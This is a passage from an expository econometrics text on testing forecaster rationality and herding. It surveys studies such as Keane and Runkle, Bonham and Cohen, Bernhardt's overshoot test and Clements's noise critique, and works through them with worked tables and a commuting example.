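Economists had been arguing about shared errors for years before Davies and Lahiri, in a debate over whether professional forecasters are rational. In this debate, forecasters are rational if they make correct use of all the relevant information they have. It follows that nobody could have predicted their errors from facts available at the time, which is how Runkle and Keane, in *Are Economic Forecasts Rational?*, explain the test to undergraduates. In practice researchers usually fit a line to past data:

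outcome = a + b × forecast

Rational forecasts should give a = 0 and b = 1, apart from chance.

Much of the early evidence came from the Livingston survey, for which the journalist Joseph Livingston asked economists for forecasts every spring and autumn. *The "Rationality" of Survey-Based Inflation Forecasts* (Hafer and Resler, 1980) describes two studies that disagreed. Pesando tested the panel's consensus forecasts for 1959 to 1969 and could not reject the hypothesis that they were rational. Figlewski and Wachtel (1981) pooled 1,864 individual forecasts from 1947 to 1975 and rejected it.

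The studies differed in more than how they combined the forecasts. Hafer and Resler tested a consensus for Pesando's period and did reject rationality. They used data that the economist John Carlson had rebuilt from the panelists' original answers, because Livingston had adjusted the published figures by judgment. The rebuilt consensus for 1959 to 1969 underestimated inflation by about 0.9 percentage points on average. Hafer and Resler also saw signs that the panelists gradually adjusted to the rising inflation of the 1960s and early 1970s, so it may be wrong to treat bias as fixed.

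These tests have a separate problem when applied to the consensus, because they can reject rationality even when every forecaster is rational. Suppose a drive normally takes 35 minutes. Ana has a tip that roadworks will add 6 minutes, and Ben has a tip that a football match will add another 4. Neither knows of the other's tip, so Ana forecasts 41 and Ben forecasts 39. The drive takes 45. Both have used their information perfectly, but their mean forecast is only 5 minutes above normal, while the outcome is 10 above. If this happens every day with different tips, the outcome always moves twice as far from normal as the mean does, so the fitted line will have b = 2 and the test will reject rationality.

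In *To Aggregate, Pool, or Neither*, Bonham and Cohen (2001) treat this problem as well known. Opposite biases like A's and C's cause a different problem, because they can make a consensus pass a test that its members would fail.

Pooling the individual forecasts avoids averaging away the tips, but the common shock makes errors from the same round related. Figlewski and Wachtel's 1,864 forecasts came from 29 years of a twice-yearly survey, so they covered at most 58 rounds, with about 32 answers in each. If half of the variance of the errors was common, the true standard error of the average error was about four times what the formula for unrelated errors gives. Many apparent proofs of irrationality would disappear after this correction.

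Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, tested individual price forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a method that remains valid when errors are correlated across forecasters, and did not reject rationality. They gave three further reasons why their result differed from earlier ones: they did not average the forecasts, they compared them with the first published figures instead of revised ones, and they thought professional forecasters had economic incentives to say what they really expected. The last reason is the weakest, given the evidence from other surveys on publicity and reputation.

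Their failure to reject rationality means only that the record is consistent with rational forecasters. When common shocks are large and targets are few, the record is also consistent with many other explanations, including shared bias. In the worked table, a bias of 2 shared by the whole panel would have gone undetected. *Rationality and heterogeneity of survey forecasts of the yen-dollar exchange rate*, a study of Japanese data, adds that the usual line-fitting test has low power, so it often misses real departures from rationality.

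One of Bonham and Cohen's two objections to pooling is that all forecasters of a target face the same outcome. Their forecasts for a single quarter differ, but a line fitted to that quarter alone has slope b = 0 because the outcome is constant. A pooled line mixes these flat lines with the relation across quarters, no matter how many forecasters take part.

Their other objection is that fitting one line to everybody makes sense only if everybody has the same a and b, a condition economists call micro-homogeneity. Bonham and Cohen proved that when this condition holds, both the pooled and the consensus estimates become accurate as data accumulate, provided that forecasts and outcomes drift over time but never drift far apart. They tested the condition on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, rejected it for a number of variables, and concluded that for those variables one can test for bias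 only forecaster by forecaster. According to Mitchell and Pearce's summary of the paper, many of the individual forecasts were biased.

Keane and Runkle's correction and Bonham and Cohen's objections can both be right because they concern different mistakes. The correction gives the pooled average a valid standard error, while the objections are about whether that average describes anyone on the panel. In the worked table, the pooled average of 0 with a standard error of 1.58 is correct, and so is the finding that A and C differ by 2.

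Davies and Lahiri's model deals with only part of Bonham and Cohen's second objection. It gives each forecaster a separate bias, which corresponds to a different a, but it does not allow for different values of b, so it does not fit a forecaster who consistently overreacts to news. Such forecasters may be common. *Augmented information rigidity test* uses estimators designed for errors with common shocks and finds overwhelming evidence that individual members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters overreact to news. After making the split, it is therefore worth checking whether a person's individual errors can be predicted from how far their forecast was from the rest of the panel. If they can, part of what the model treats as individual error is a consistent habit of that forecaster.

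Tests for bias in individual forecasters also have to account for the common shock. Mitchell and Pearce tested 33 economists who had each made at least twenty forecasts for the Wall Street Journal between 1982 and 2002. For the Treasury bill rate, seven of the 33 had an average error that differed from zero at the 5 percent level, where chance alone would produce one or two. Some of those seven were probably biased, but a long run of surprises in one direction can also push many people's averages away from zero together. In about half of the surveys, most of the panel's errors on this rate had the same sign. Subtracting the common shock from each error before testing removes this problem, but the test then shows only whether an economist leans further than the rest of the panel.

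## Judge what the common shock says about copying

In the worked table, common shocks made up 87 percent of the squared error of A, B and C. That figure alone is not enough to tell whether they copied one another, but copying might still be detectable from the other parts of the split, depending on how it changes each part.

### Herding and better data can leave the same errors

Suppose each person reports (1 − w) times their own estimate plus w times the panel's average. The weight w measures how strongly they herd, from 0 for honest forecasters to 1 when everyone reports the average. Herding doesn't change the consensus or its error, because the reports have the same average as the original estimates. But it multiplies each person's distance from that average by (1 − w), so the variance of the individual errors is multiplied by (1 − w)².

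If A, B and C all move halfway to the average, so that w = 0.5, their errors become:

| Forecaster | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1 | 2.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2.5 | −1 | 2.5 | −4 | 0 |
| C | 2.5 | −1 | 1 | −4.5 | −0.5 |

The common shocks are still 3, −1, 2 and −4. The variance of the individual errors has fallen from 1 to 0.25, A's and C's biases have halved, and the shocks' share of the squared error has risen from 87 to 96 percent.

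So herding changes the split, but other things can change it in exactly the same way. Suppose A, B and C had differed only because each had to guess some figures the government had not yet published. Then a free bulletin gives them all good estimates, and their individual errors halve. Those errors had always cancelled out in the average, so the consensus does not improve, and the same unforeseen events still affect all three forecasts. The result is exactly the table above, although nobody has looked at anyone else's forecast.

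Better data would often reduce the common shock too. This does not help a researcher, who sees only the shocks that occurred and cannot compare them with those a worse-informed panel would have had.

Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), writing about investors, say that a person herds when knowing what others have decided changes that person's own decision. This is difficult to identify from survey data because people may have seen others' views before responding, and the data don't include what they would have reported otherwise.

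Driver, Trapani and Urga (2013), in *On the use of cross-sectional measures of forecast uncertainty*, say forecasts may be correlated because of herding or because some forecasters partly share private information, as two clients of one consultant might. Meade and Driver modelled how British forecasters revise their numbers. They considered whether someone might move closer to the consensus because of extra information or a wish to conform, and judged that the answer was "likely to be unknowable". One way around this problem is to randomise what information forecasters can see, as *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* does in an experiment with people who forecast company earnings.

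The split can rule out wholesale copying when individual errors or differences in bias are large, because both would be zero if everyone repeated one number. If both are small, the split doesn't settle whether forecasters copied one another.

### One person's mistake can become everyone's

Herding toward the average leaves the consensus unchanged, but copying an early forecaster can make it worse. Suppose A misreads a report and publishes first, with an error of 6, while B and C would have been exactly right working alone. Leaving bias aside, the split between common and individual error depends on how B and C use A's forecast.

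| What B and C do | Errors of A, B and C | Common shock | Individual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore A | 6, 0, 0 | 2 | 4, −2, −2 |
| Move halfway to A's forecast | 6, 3, 3 | 4 | 2, −1, −1 |
| Adopt A's forecast | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0, 0, 0 |

The split would give the same last row if all three had worked alone and missed the same recession. The shared part is a shock in the model's terms, but here it began as one person's mistake.

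Copying an error does more damage in a larger panel. Among forty forecasters, an error of 6 that nobody copies moves the consensus by 0.15. If the other 39 all copy it, the consensus moves by the full 6 and is no more accurate than the first published forecast. Repeated rounds of forecasting can have a similar effect more slowly. Meade and Driver describe a model by Gallo and co-authors in which people mix their own last forecast with the last published consensus, and such a panel can settle on a wrong value.

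Forecast dates would help to separate these cases, because nobody can copy a forecast that hasn't been made yet. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, dates only help between rounds, since the Philadelphia Fed doesn't know when within a round each panelist decided. The mistake can also come from outside the panel, as LEAP's low starting figure for working hours did. Panelists who relied on that figure would show a common shock without having copied each other.

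### When forecasters agree more than they are right

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to detect herding by comparing the spread among forecasters with the size of their errors. Guedj and Bouchaud, in *Experts' earning forecasts* (2004), studied analysts' forecasts of company earnings in the United States, Europe, Britain and Japan from 1987 to 2004. They found that the typical error of the consensus was three to ten times the spread among the analysts. They called this the herding ratio, and wrote that so small a spread "can only be explained by a copy-cat mechanism".

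They considered the possibility that competent analysts with the same information would naturally agree, but rejected it because the errors were so large. They reasoned that information that left analysts so far from the truth must have been ambiguous, and that ambiguous information should produce disagreement. But information can be clear and still leave out most of what matters. Analysts may all read a company's sales figures the same way, and none may foresee a fire at its main factory.

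The worked table gives a ratio of this kind without any copying. The typical error of A, B and C, taken as the square root of the average squared error, is 2.94. Their typical distance from the average forecast is 1.08, so the error is 2.7 times the spread. Dividing the consensus error by the spread, as Guedj and Bouchaud do, gives 2.5. These high ratios come from shocks that hit all three, along with some fixed biases and individual slips.

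The 2.7 is the 87 percent in another form. The total squared error is 104, of which the common shocks account for 90 and the spread for 14. The square root of 104/14 is 2.7, and 90/104 is 87 percent. Likewise, a ratio of three between the consensus error and the spread means that about 90 percent of the squared error is common, and a ratio of ten means 99 percent. The herding ratio therefore measures the size of the common shock, and it has the same weakness as the 87 percent when used as evidence of copying.

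Gualdi and De Martino (2009), in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, make the same inference but state its premise more openly. They expect a ratio near 1 from independent forecasters with entirely different information. Few real panels meet that condition, since most economists read the same statistics.

Marinovic and colleagues cite Guedj and Bouchaud's inference and show why it can fail. When private information is poor, honest forecasters stay close to what everybody already expects, and therefore to one another.

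The drive to work gives a numerical example of this. Everybody expects it to take 35 minutes, and the actual time typically differs from that by 10. Suppose very many housemates each hear a private tip about the drive every evening. If the tips are typically off by 30 minutes, an honest housemate should move only a tenth of the way from 35 toward the tip. If they are typically off by 10, they are as accurate as the shared expectation, and an honest housemate should move halfway. Now suppose the housemates with good tips herd and make only half of that move, so they go a quarter of the way.

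| | Poor tips, honest reports | Good tips, herding |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of a tip | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Share of the way to the tip, honestly | a tenth | a half |
| Share of the way to the tip, as reported | a tenth | a quarter |
| Spread of the reports | 3 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Typical error of the consensus | 9 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Error divided by spread | 3 | 3 |
| Typical distance of a report from 35 | 3.2 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

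The ratio is 3 in both houses. The herders stand slightly further from the general expectation because their tips are better. Chen and Jiang (2005) make the general point in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information* that distance from the consensus is a poor measure of boldness or herding, because it depends on how good someone's information is as well as on how they report it.

Guedj and Bouchaud's analysts may well have had poor information, like the house with poor tips. Their forecasts a year ahead were about as accurate as assuming that earnings would not change. The ratio was also lower in continental Europe than in the United States. Guedj and Bouchaud suggested that this was because analysts from different countries herd less, but such analysts may equally well have different information.

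More direct evidence suggests the opposite. In *Essays in organizational economics* (2001), Zitzewitz used earnings forecasts from the same source, the Institutional Brokers Estimate System, and found that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus by a factor of about 2.4. If so, honest reports would have had a smaller spread and an even higher herding ratio.

### What the outcome can reveal

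Zitzewitz's result depends on evidence that the split leaves out, namely how forecasts that depart from the consensus compare with the outcome. If the outcome regularly lies further from the consensus than those forecasts, in the same direction, the forecasters moved away from the consensus less than their information justified.

Let c be a consensus that a forecaster could see before answering, m the forecaster's best estimate after seeing it, and x the outcome. If m makes good use of what the forecaster knows, then x will differ from c by m − c on average. A line fitted to predict x − c from m − c therefore has a slope of 1.

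A forecaster who herds reports r instead of m:

r = (1 − w) × m + w × c

The reported departure is then smaller than the honest one:

r − c = (1 − w) × (m − c)

Herding shrinks the reported departure without changing the outcome, so x − c stays the same and the slope rises to 1/(1 − w). With w = 0.2, the slope is 1.25.

Carla's tip shows the same thing. The general expectation was 35 minutes and her honest forecast was 45. If she shrinks that 10-minute difference by a fifth, she reports 43, which is 8 minutes above the expectation. On mornings like this one the drive takes 45 minutes on average, 10 above the expectation, so the slope is 10/8, or 1.25. In the two houses from the table, the slope is 1 for the honest reports and 2 for the herding ones, so it can distinguish the two panels when the herding ratio cannot.

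The formula with w is a new rearrangement of a published result. Chen and Jiang write h for the weight that private information deserves and k for the weight an analyst gives it. They define the analyst's error as forecast minus outcome, and fitting a line to that error gives a slope of 1 − h/k. Fitting the line to the outcome's departure instead gives a slope of h/k. A herder gives private information only (1 − w) of the weight it deserves, so k = (1 − w)h and the slope is 1/(1 − w). Exaggeration gives a slope below 1, and Zitzewitz's factor of 2.4 corresponds to a slope of about 0.42.

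Davies and Lahiri's split can't account for this evidence because it assumes that individual errors are unrelated to common shocks. Suppose Carla alone has a good tip on a morning when the drive takes longer than expected. Everyone's error is positive, but hers is smaller than the others', so her individual error is negative when the shock is positive. Private information tends to produce this pattern. If the covariance between shocks and individual errors is zero, people's departures from the panel's average don't help predict the outcome, and the slope is 0.

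For the panel as a whole, the covariance between individual errors and the common shock is zero whatever the forecasts. The individual errors for each target add up to zero, so they still add up to zero when each is multiplied by that target's shock. In the worked table, the separate slopes for A, B and C are −2, 0.5 and 1.5, and the slope for all three together is exactly 0.

A researcher can still use the assumption to test for private information. After making Davies and Lahiri's split, they can check whether one person's individual errors regularly have the opposite sign to the common shocks. If they do, that person knew something the rest of the panel did not. Four targets are far too few for this test, and the slopes of A, B and C are what chance would produce.

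It is better to test for herding by measuring how far forecasts depart from a consensus published before anyone answered, such as the previous round's median. The new forecasts do not have to balance around that number, so the panel's slope is not automatically zero.

An old consensus causes a different problem because it misses public news that came out later. Suppose this news has three times the variance of people's private information. A forecaster gives the news its full weight but reduces the weight on their private information by a fifth, which moves the forecast toward what everybody now expects. The slope is then 1.04 instead of 1.25, because most of the forecast's departure from the old consensus comes from the fully weighted news. In a field where much happens between surveys, such as AI, a slope close to 1 is weak evidence against herding.

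The test also needs many targets, because a line fitted to a single target is flat, as in Bonham and Cohen's objection to pooling. If forecasters' private information is as good as the general expectation and they herd with w = 0.2, the test needs about 100 independent targets from one forecaster before the gap between 1.25 and 1 reaches two standard errors. Even with an unlimited number of forecasters, it would need about 50 targets, or more than twelve years of quarterly ones.

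A slope different from 1 shows that people gave their private information the wrong weight, but not why. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, explain errors in the Survey of Professional Forecasters by supposing that panelists underestimate how noisy their private information is. This overconfidence would push the slope below 1 even if panelists had no wish to stand out. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, questions whether macroeconomic forecasters have much private information, and warns that noise in their forecasts can look like herding. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a related test to withstand common shocks and correlated information.

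A slope above 1 can also arise when someone sincerely trusts the consensus too much, for example by counting ten published opinions as ten pieces of evidence when nine of them repeat the tenth. Their forecast is their honest best estimate, but it gives too little weight to what they know themselves, which produces the same pattern in the outcomes as herding.

### Why honest deference passes the test

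The slope doesn't help when people defer sensibly. If Ben defers every evening to a published average of 35 minutes, he never departs from the consensus, so we can't fit a line to his forecasts alone. Including his answers in a regression for the whole house, with the line running through zero, doesn't change the slope.

The same holds for people who defer almost completely. A housemate whose tip deserves 1 percent of the weight, and who moves 1 percent of the way toward it, has a slope of 1, as does one whose tip deserves half the weight and who moves halfway. Chen and Jiang's comparison of k with h shows whether someone used their information properly, even if they had very little.

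In a panel of 300 people, 290 could therefore form their views by deferring to the other ten, and the panel would still have a slope of 1. Clarke's suspicion about dates for advanced AI could be entirely true of such a panel. If the ten made a mistake, the other 290 would repeat it in good faith, and it would appear in the split as a common shock.

A second calculation can identify the people who add nothing. The square of the slope times a person's average squared departure from the consensus is the amount by which that person's private information could reduce the consensus's average squared error. In the house with poor tips, the 35-minute expectation has an average squared error of 100, and each housemate's information could reduce it by 10. In the house with good tips, each housemate's information could reduce it by 50. Herding does not change these figures, because the steeper slope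 exactly offsets the smaller departures. Ben's figure is 0. Zitzewitz's method also measures how much information each analyst adds. The forecasts of the top tenth of analysts contain roughly six times as much information as those of the bottom 40 percent.

A zero doesn't show that someone deferred, though. Suppose a fourth housemate, Dana, works through the public traffic data behind the published average every evening and always arrives at the same number. Like Ben, she adds no information, and her record is identical to his. Their forecasts would differ only if the published average contained an arithmetic error, which Dana would probably notice and Ben would pass on.

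Analysts do seem to influence one another even without evidence of strategic herding. In *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, Cohn and Juergens (2014) developed a method for separating analysts' effect on one another from news that reaches several of them. When a new earnings forecast was higher than another analyst's latest one, the other analyst raised theirs by 0.21 to 0.36 cents for each cent of difference. Analysts with better reputations had more influence, but Cohn and Juergens found no support for the idea that analysts herd to protect their careers. If the analysts who moved were giving a well-informed colleague about the right weight, their forecasts would have a slope of 1.

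## Test whether forecasters lean toward the consensus

The slope from the last section uses the size of every error, so one extreme outcome can distort it. Bernhardt and colleagues built a test that uses only whether each forecast was too high or too low. They designed it to study analysts' forecasts of company earnings, and economists have since applied it to forecasts of growth, housing starts, interest rates and exchange rates.

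### Counting overshoots

If forecasters report the middle of the range they consider possible, their forecasts should be too high half the time and too low half the time, whether they are above or below the consensus.

Herding upsets this balance. When everyone expected a 35-minute drive and Carla had her tip, her honest forecast was 45 minutes. If she shades it to 43, she is still above the consensus, but the drive will be shorter than her forecast only about 39 percent of the time. If she exaggerates to 47, it will be shorter about 61 percent of the time. (Both figures suppose that the tip and the general expectation are each typically 10 minutes off, with errors that follow a bell curve.)

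So a researcher takes all the forecasts above the consensus and works out what share of them overshot the outcome. For the forecasts below the consensus, the researcher works out what share undershot it. The test statistic, S, is the average of the two shares:

S = ½ × (share of high forecasts that overshoot + share of low forecasts that undershoot)

Honest forecasts give an S of about ½. Herding lowers S below ½, and anti-herding raises it above ½. With H forecasts above the consensus and L below it, the standard error for an honest panel is ¼ × √(1/H + 1/L).

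Suppose a panel has made 380 forecasts. Of the 200 above the consensus, 116 overshot, which is 58 percent. Of the 180 below it, 99 undershot, which is 55 percent. S is therefore 0.565, with a standard error of 0.026. That is 2.5 standard errors above ½. An honest panel would land at least that far from ½ by chance about once in 90 tries, so most researchers would report anti-herding.

The amount of anti-herding this implies depends on how good the forecasters' private information is. If it is as good as Carla's, forecasters who overstate every departure from the consensus by a fifth would produce an S of about 0.56, while those who understate every departure by a fifth, which is herding with w = 0.2, would produce about 0.44.

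The overshoot test needs more data than the slope because it ignores the size of the misses. It takes about 250 independent forecasts to detect herding of that strength, while the slope needed about 100 independent targets.

### Why a shared surprise cancels out

Suppose everyone on a panel is honest and an unexpected boom raises the outcomes. Forecasts above the consensus might then overshoot 30 percent of the time instead of 50, and forecasts below it might undershoot 70 percent of the time. The average of the two rates is still 50 percent. Shared pessimism has the same effect as a boom, and shared optimism or a slump swaps the two rates.

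Forecasts of US housing starts, the number of new homes builders begin, show why both halves of the test are necessary. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, used monthly forecasts from 1989 to 2009, when forecasters often underestimated how far building would rise. Exactly half of the current-year forecasts above the consensus were too high, so looking only at these would suggest the forecasters were honest. But 70 percent of the forecasts below the consensus were too low. S is 0.600, which suggests anti-herding.

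The cancelling works best when forecasts lie on both sides of the consensus in every round. They almost always do if the consensus comes from the same round. The test should use the previous round's consensus, which forecasters could have known, but big news between rounds can then move all the forecasts to one side of it.

Suppose the 380 forecasts came from 20 economists over 19 quarters, and that all 20 were above the previous consensus in ten quarters and below it in the other nine. If each quarter's surprise put nearly all of them on the same side of the outcome, the forecasts amount to roughly 19 independent observations. The standard error is then close to 0.115, and an S of 0.565 is only about half a standard error from ½. If the panel had split evenly in every quarter, the standard error of 0.026, which treats all 380 forecasts as independent, would if anything be too large. A researcher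 can check for this problem by counting how the panel divided in each quarter, or can estimate the standard error from repeated samples of whole quarters.

### Watching how people revise

Other tests don't require a known outcome. They check whether one person's successive forecasts of the same target move toward the consensus.

Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002), in *Copycats and Common Swings*, used a monthly poll in which each forecaster predicts a year's GDP growth 24 times, from January of the year before to December of the year itself. They studied forecasts for the United States, Britain and Japan for 1993 to 1996, and fitted this equation to them:

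new forecast = a + p × own last forecast + q × last average + s × last spread

p measures how firmly people stick to their own view, and q measures how far they follow the panel's last average. The spread term accounts for forecasts converging as the year ends. Gallo and colleagues concluded that the previous month's average influenced people's new forecasts.

They insist on checking q as well as whether a forecaster's distance from the average shrinks. Suppose one firm predicts high growth and never changes its forecast, while the others gradually move toward it. The firm's distance from the average shrinks, but it has imitated nobody, and its q is zero.

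A positive q can arise without copying, because the last average contains news that came out after some people made their own last forecasts. A forecaster who catches up with that news will seem to follow the average. Gallo and colleagues mention, but do not analyse, a strong tendency among British forecasters to cluster around the Treasury's forecast. A regression on the panel's average could easily miss that kind of copying.

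In the article on herding from the last section, Clements uses a simpler relative of this equation:

revision = a + b × (own earlier forecast − consensus)

A negative b means that people who were above the consensus tend to lower their forecasts and people who were below it tend to raise theirs, which researchers read as herding. A positive b suggests anti-herding.

The test assumes that an honest forecaster's next revision is unpredictable. This is reasonable if the consensus in the equation was public when the forecaster made the earlier forecast, because someone who uses information well has already taken it into account. If the consensus came out later, the test can go badly wrong. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla forecast 28, 35 and 39 minutes, which average 34. Then the radio announces that a lane has closed, and all three change their forecasts to 45. Their gaps from the average were −6,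 1 and 5, and their revisions are 17, 10 and 6, so the slope b is −1 even though none of them has seen another's forecast. Clements proves that b is also −1 in a model of honest forecasters who see the latest official figure before each new forecast.

The test can also miss herding. Suppose Carla shades her forecast toward the consensus on Monday, writing 43, then hears no further news and writes 43 again on Tuesday. Her revision is zero, so the equation shows no herding, although she herded both times. The test detects only people who move closer to the consensus from one forecast to the next.

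### What economists have found

Most results from the overshoot test point to anti-herding. Bernhardt and colleagues found it among earnings analysts, which agrees with Zitzewitz's estimate that analysts exaggerate their differences. In *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?*, Clements (2015) applied the test to US forecasts of annual growth and inflation and found that forecasters tended to exaggerate their differences at every horizon except the shortest, where they tended to herd.

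Pierdzioch and colleagues applied the test to more than 20,000 forecasts of housing starts from 142 forecasters. Rülke and colleagues applied it to nearly 227,000 forecasts of GDP growth in 45 countries, comparing each forecast with the other forecasters' average from the previous month. The table shows a selection of S values from both studies.

| Forecasts | S, current year | S, next year |
|---|---|---|
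| Housing starts, Japan | 0.649 | 0.630 |
| Housing starts, United States | 0.600 | 0.576 |
| Housing starts, Canada | 0.585 | 0.547 |
| GDP growth, Japan | 0.598 | 0.607 |
| GDP growth, Australia | 0.545 | 0.661 |
| GDP growth, Italy | 0.498 | 0.499 |
| GDP growth, Mexico | 0.460 | 0.543 |
| GDP growth, Estonia | 0.428 | 0.419 |

For the current year, S was significantly above ½ in 20 of the 45 countries and significantly below it in nine. For the next year, the counts were 31 and five. The countries with herding were mostly developing economies or former communist ones. Estonia's figures come from fewer than 500 forecasts by 13 forecasters.

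The anti-herding is stronger for currencies. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *A Note on Forecasting Emerging Market Exchange Rates*, found an S of 0.676 in 4,765 one-month forecasts for 18 currencies. Because the forecasters may not have known the panel's average when they answered, the researchers repeated the test with two public rates in its place, the current exchange rate and the forward rate (the rate agreed today for a later exchange). The results were very similar.

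Whether interest-rate forecasters appear to herd depends on the test. Bewley and Fiebig, in a study that Clements reviews, found herding in about half of their forecasters, but their method couldn't separate people who simply followed the consensus from people who learned something useful from the previous consensus. When economists applied the overshoot test to interest-rate forecasts from many countries, they mostly found anti-herding.

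Studies of economic forecasters have gone from mostly finding herding to mostly finding anti-herding. Clements lists 20 such studies. Six of the seven published up to 2003 reported herding. Of the 13 published from 2009 on, only one reported plain herding and nine reported anti-herding. Economists' behaviour may have changed, but the shift may also come from a change in method, since many of the later studies use a test that Bernhardt and colleagues published in 2006.

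Pierdzioch and colleagues found that, in Canada and the United States, the housing forecasters with the highest S also made the largest errors. These forecasters may have sacrificed accuracy to get attention, or their forecasts may simply have been erratic.

Rülke and colleagues found that herding rises in a crisis. Their index counts how many of six kinds of trouble, such as a banking crisis or a currency crash, a country suffers in a given year. In calm years S was about 0.57, and each additional kind of trouble lowered it by about 0.07, so two at once would bring it clearly below ½. They think forecasters seek safety in the consensus when forecasting gets hard, although they say their data can't establish the reason. Forecasters who ignored everyone else but were reluctant to abandon their own last number would produce the same result. In a slump their forecasts would fall below the old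 consensus, but not far enough, and in the recovery they would rise above it, but again not far enough.

### When the two kinds of test disagree

In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a European Central Bank working paper, Allayioti and Garratt ran both kinds of test on the same forecasters. They used forecasts of nine currencies against the US dollar from 1995 to 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. They ran a separate regression for each forecaster with at least ten forecasts for a currency and horizon.

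Besides S and the revision test, they regressed each forecaster's error on the gap between the forecast and the consensus. A negative slope means that forecasts tend to lie too far from the consensus, which indicates anti-herding. This slope equals the last section's slope minus 1. The table shows the percentage of forecasters with each result, averaged over the nine currencies.

| Result | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
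|---|---|---|---|
| Herding, from revisions and the same survey's consensus | 92 | 88 | 82 |
| Herding, from revisions and an older consensus | 44 | 47 | no data |
| Herding, from errors | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Anti-herding, from errors | 33 | 53 | 59 |
| S above ½ | 73 | 81 | 78 |

The first row is the least trustworthy because it uses a consensus that forecasters could not yet have seen, as in the closed lane example. With an older consensus, the share of forecasters who appear to herd falls by half. Even so, nearly half of forecasters seem to lean toward the consensus when judged by their revisions, but almost none do when judged by their errors.

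Allayioti and Garratt checked whether uncertainty could explain the pattern. They added measures of economic policy uncertainty, market volatility and geopolitical risk to the regressions, and the results hardly changed.

Clements had found the same contradiction in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using about 150 panelists who had each made at least ten forecasts at a given horizon. For inflation, the revision test showed herding in 57 to 67 percent of them, depending on the horizon, while the error test showed anti-herding in 58 to 66 percent. A majority of the panel could hardly be doing both. The tests conflicted in the same way for output growth, though the shares were lower.

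### Noise looks like herding and anti-herding at once

Clements's explanation is that many forecasts contain noise, meaning changes that don't make them more accurate. Suppose that Ben means to write 35 but for no good reason writes 39. The next evening he doesn't repeat the slip, so his forecast drops back toward the average, which counts as herding in the revision test. But the slip also put his forecast above the consensus without making the drive any longer, so he will probably overshoot, which counts as anti-herding in the overshoot test.

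Noise in this sense includes more than careless mistakes. Clements also counts forecasters who give private information the wrong weight, hold to a fixed belief about long-run growth, use a worse model than their colleagues, or forecast high because they find it more embarrassing to be too low. None of these forecasters considers what others forecast.

Noise can also hide herding. Without noise, the last section's slope is 1/(1 − w). Let honest estimates differ from the consensus with a variance of 1, and let the noise in the reports have a variance of n. The slope becomes:

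slope = (1 − w) / ((1 − w)² + n)

With w = 0.2 and n = 0.16, the slope is 0.8/(0.64 + 0.16) = 1. These forecasters hold back a fifth of what they know, but their slope is the same as for honest forecasters. The slope equals 1 whenever n = w × (1 − w).

The next table gives the slope and S for forecasters who all herd with w = 0.2, again assuming that private information is as good as the general expectation.

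| Variance of the noise | Slope | S | What a researcher would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.44 | Herding |
| 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Honest forecasts |
| 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.55 | Anti-herding |

The noise need not be large. If honest estimates typically differ from the consensus by 7 minutes, the second row requires a typical slip of less than 3 minutes and the third row requires about 4. An S above ½ means that forecasts depart from the consensus by more than the forecasters' information justifies. Noise can cause this even when forecasters are shading toward the consensus, so an S above ½ doesn't rule out herding.

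Clements looked for a test that noise would not distort. He took the equation of Gallo and colleagues, replaced the last average with an older one that everyone had seen, and rearranged the equation to predict a forecaster's new distance from that average. He then tested whether the level of the older average improved the prediction once the equation included the forecaster's previous distance from it. Noise alone should not make it do so. It improved the prediction for only 13 to 20 percent of the panelists, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. Clements concluded that the evidence for either herding or anti-herding in this survey is weak, and that the panelists differ mainly because of noise or because none of them sees the state of the economy clearly.

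Allayioti and Garratt reply that this criticism applies less to currencies, because currency strategists compete for clients, which makes deliberate anti-herding plausible. They also consider the error-based tests more reliable. But Clements's argument covers those tests too, since noise makes honest forecasters look like anti-herders in them. The currency forecasts also contained very little information. At horizons up to six months, more than nine in ten forecasters did worse than someone who always predicted no change. Such uninformative departures from the consensus will overshoot, whether the forecaster wants attention, is overconfident, or is guessing.

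Evidence on forecasters' motives has to come from changes in their incentives. Gemmi and Valchev find that the pattern disappears from forecasts without strategic incentives, which favours deliberate anti-herding among economists. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* reaches the opposite conclusion for earnings analysts, using mergers between brokerage firms. When two brokerages merge, a company that both followed usually loses an analyst for reasons unrelated to its profits. In the study's theoretical model, having more forecasters narrows the spread of their forecasts only if each wants to be close to the others, and widens it only if each wants to stand apart. The mergers gave strong evidence of an incentive to herd. This result doesn't strictly contradict an S above ½, because the same forecasts can contain both an incentive to herd and a good deal of noise. But the result depends on the model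 being right about why the spread changes.

### A slow consensus made of jumpy people

Panels can also look as if their members copy one another when they are merely late. Coibion and Gorodnichenko measured this in 2015 with a regression on the consensus alone:

error of the consensus = a + b × latest revision of the consensus

If the panel used all its information at once, its revisions would not predict its errors and b would be zero. A positive b means the consensus moved in the right direction but not far enough.

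Suppose half of the housemates read the traffic news on any given evening. One day the news justifies raising the forecast from 35 minutes to 45. The readers forecast 45 and the others stay at 35, so the average rises by 5 minutes to 40. It is still 5 minutes too low, so b is 1. In general, if a share u of the panel has not updated, b equals u/(1 − u).

Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at about 1.2 for inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. If forecasters update at random times, this means that 55 percent of them miss the news in any given quarter, and that each person goes six to seven months between updates on average. The estimate is equally consistent with a panel whose members all update constantly but see only noisy data about the economy, and so reasonably revise their forecasts a little at a time.

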